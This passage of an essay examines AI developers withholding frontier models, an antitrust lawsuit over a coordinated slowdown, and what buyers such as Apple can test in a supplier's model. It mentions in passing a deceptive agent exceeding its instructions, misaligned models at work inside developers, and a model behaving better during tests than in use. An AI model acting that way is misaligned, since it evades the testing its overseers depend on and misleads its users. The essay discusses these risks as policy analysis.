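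This is good evidence that a developer under heavy commercial pressure can hold back a model, but weaker evidence that it would accept a large loss to do so. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers didn't wait long. A deceptive agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product to sell to a bank. Like the companies in the example with $8 billion accidents, OpenAI may have found waiting more profitable as well as safer. A harder test would be a model that customers love and whose dangers they can't see.

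Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that many employees at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would be expensive, because the companies would have no revenue from customers to pay for training those models.

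Withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow the race. The developer can still use it to write code, run experiments and train the next model. If that speeds up research, the company may gain more than it loses in sales. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and warned in its prospectus about misaligned models at work inside the company. Outsiders would also have fewer chances to find an internal model's faults.

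### Is a slowdown collusion?

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. A day earlier, Karpf noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's essay.

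American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, but lets them reach the same decision separately. The subscribers therefore need to show that the companies agreed on something, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of that. Still, their complaint isn't absurd, because in the example above an agreement to wait raises each developer's profit from $4 billion to $9 billion, and customers get the new models three months late. Companies could also use safety as an excuse for such an agreement when there was little danger.

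The lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because lawyers may advise executives to say less to one another. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid much of the problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with one another.

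### What can a buyer check?

Large buyers might provide some of the caution that the race discourages. Apple has a valuable brand to protect and can wait. Its iPhone sales kept growing while the new Siri was late. A model developer would find it much harder to miss its own deadline by more than a year.

Apple has also made demands of Google, such as its checks on the machines in Google's data centres, but these control who can read a request, not how the model behaves. Both companies said Apple chose Gemini for its capability. Their unpublished contract may include safety tests or a right to inspect Gemini's training, but neither company has said so.

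Apple can change some of a model's behaviour through its own training and test the result. Ordinary tests catch common mistakes but often miss rare ones. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in a million requests. A buyer that tries 10,000 prompts has only a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If a tenth of Siri's 2.5 billion daily requests went to that model, the harmful behaviour would occur about 250 times a day. The buyer would need to try about 3 million prompts to have a 95 percent chance of catching it beforehand, and even that might fail if the model behaved better during tests.

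Privacy can also interfere with safety. Apple's servers don't keep users' requests, so neither Apple nor Google can search old ones for signs that somebody was planning a cyberattack. Most users would reasonably prefer this to having a company store their questions, but it means the system can only stop misuse as it happens.

Some buyers press for fewer restrictions. The American government wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked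 the full court to hear the case and warns investors that the dispute could deter other customers.

Public evidence suggests that buyers press suppliers hardest about problems they or their customers would notice, such as errors, delays and leaks of private data. Buyers seem to leave the dangers that come from training mostly to the developer. Embedded evaluators could partly fill that gap because they could watch a model's training as well as judge its answers. Apple could refuse to renew a contract unless its supplier admitted these evaluators. That threat would be most effective while several developers have models good enough for Siri.
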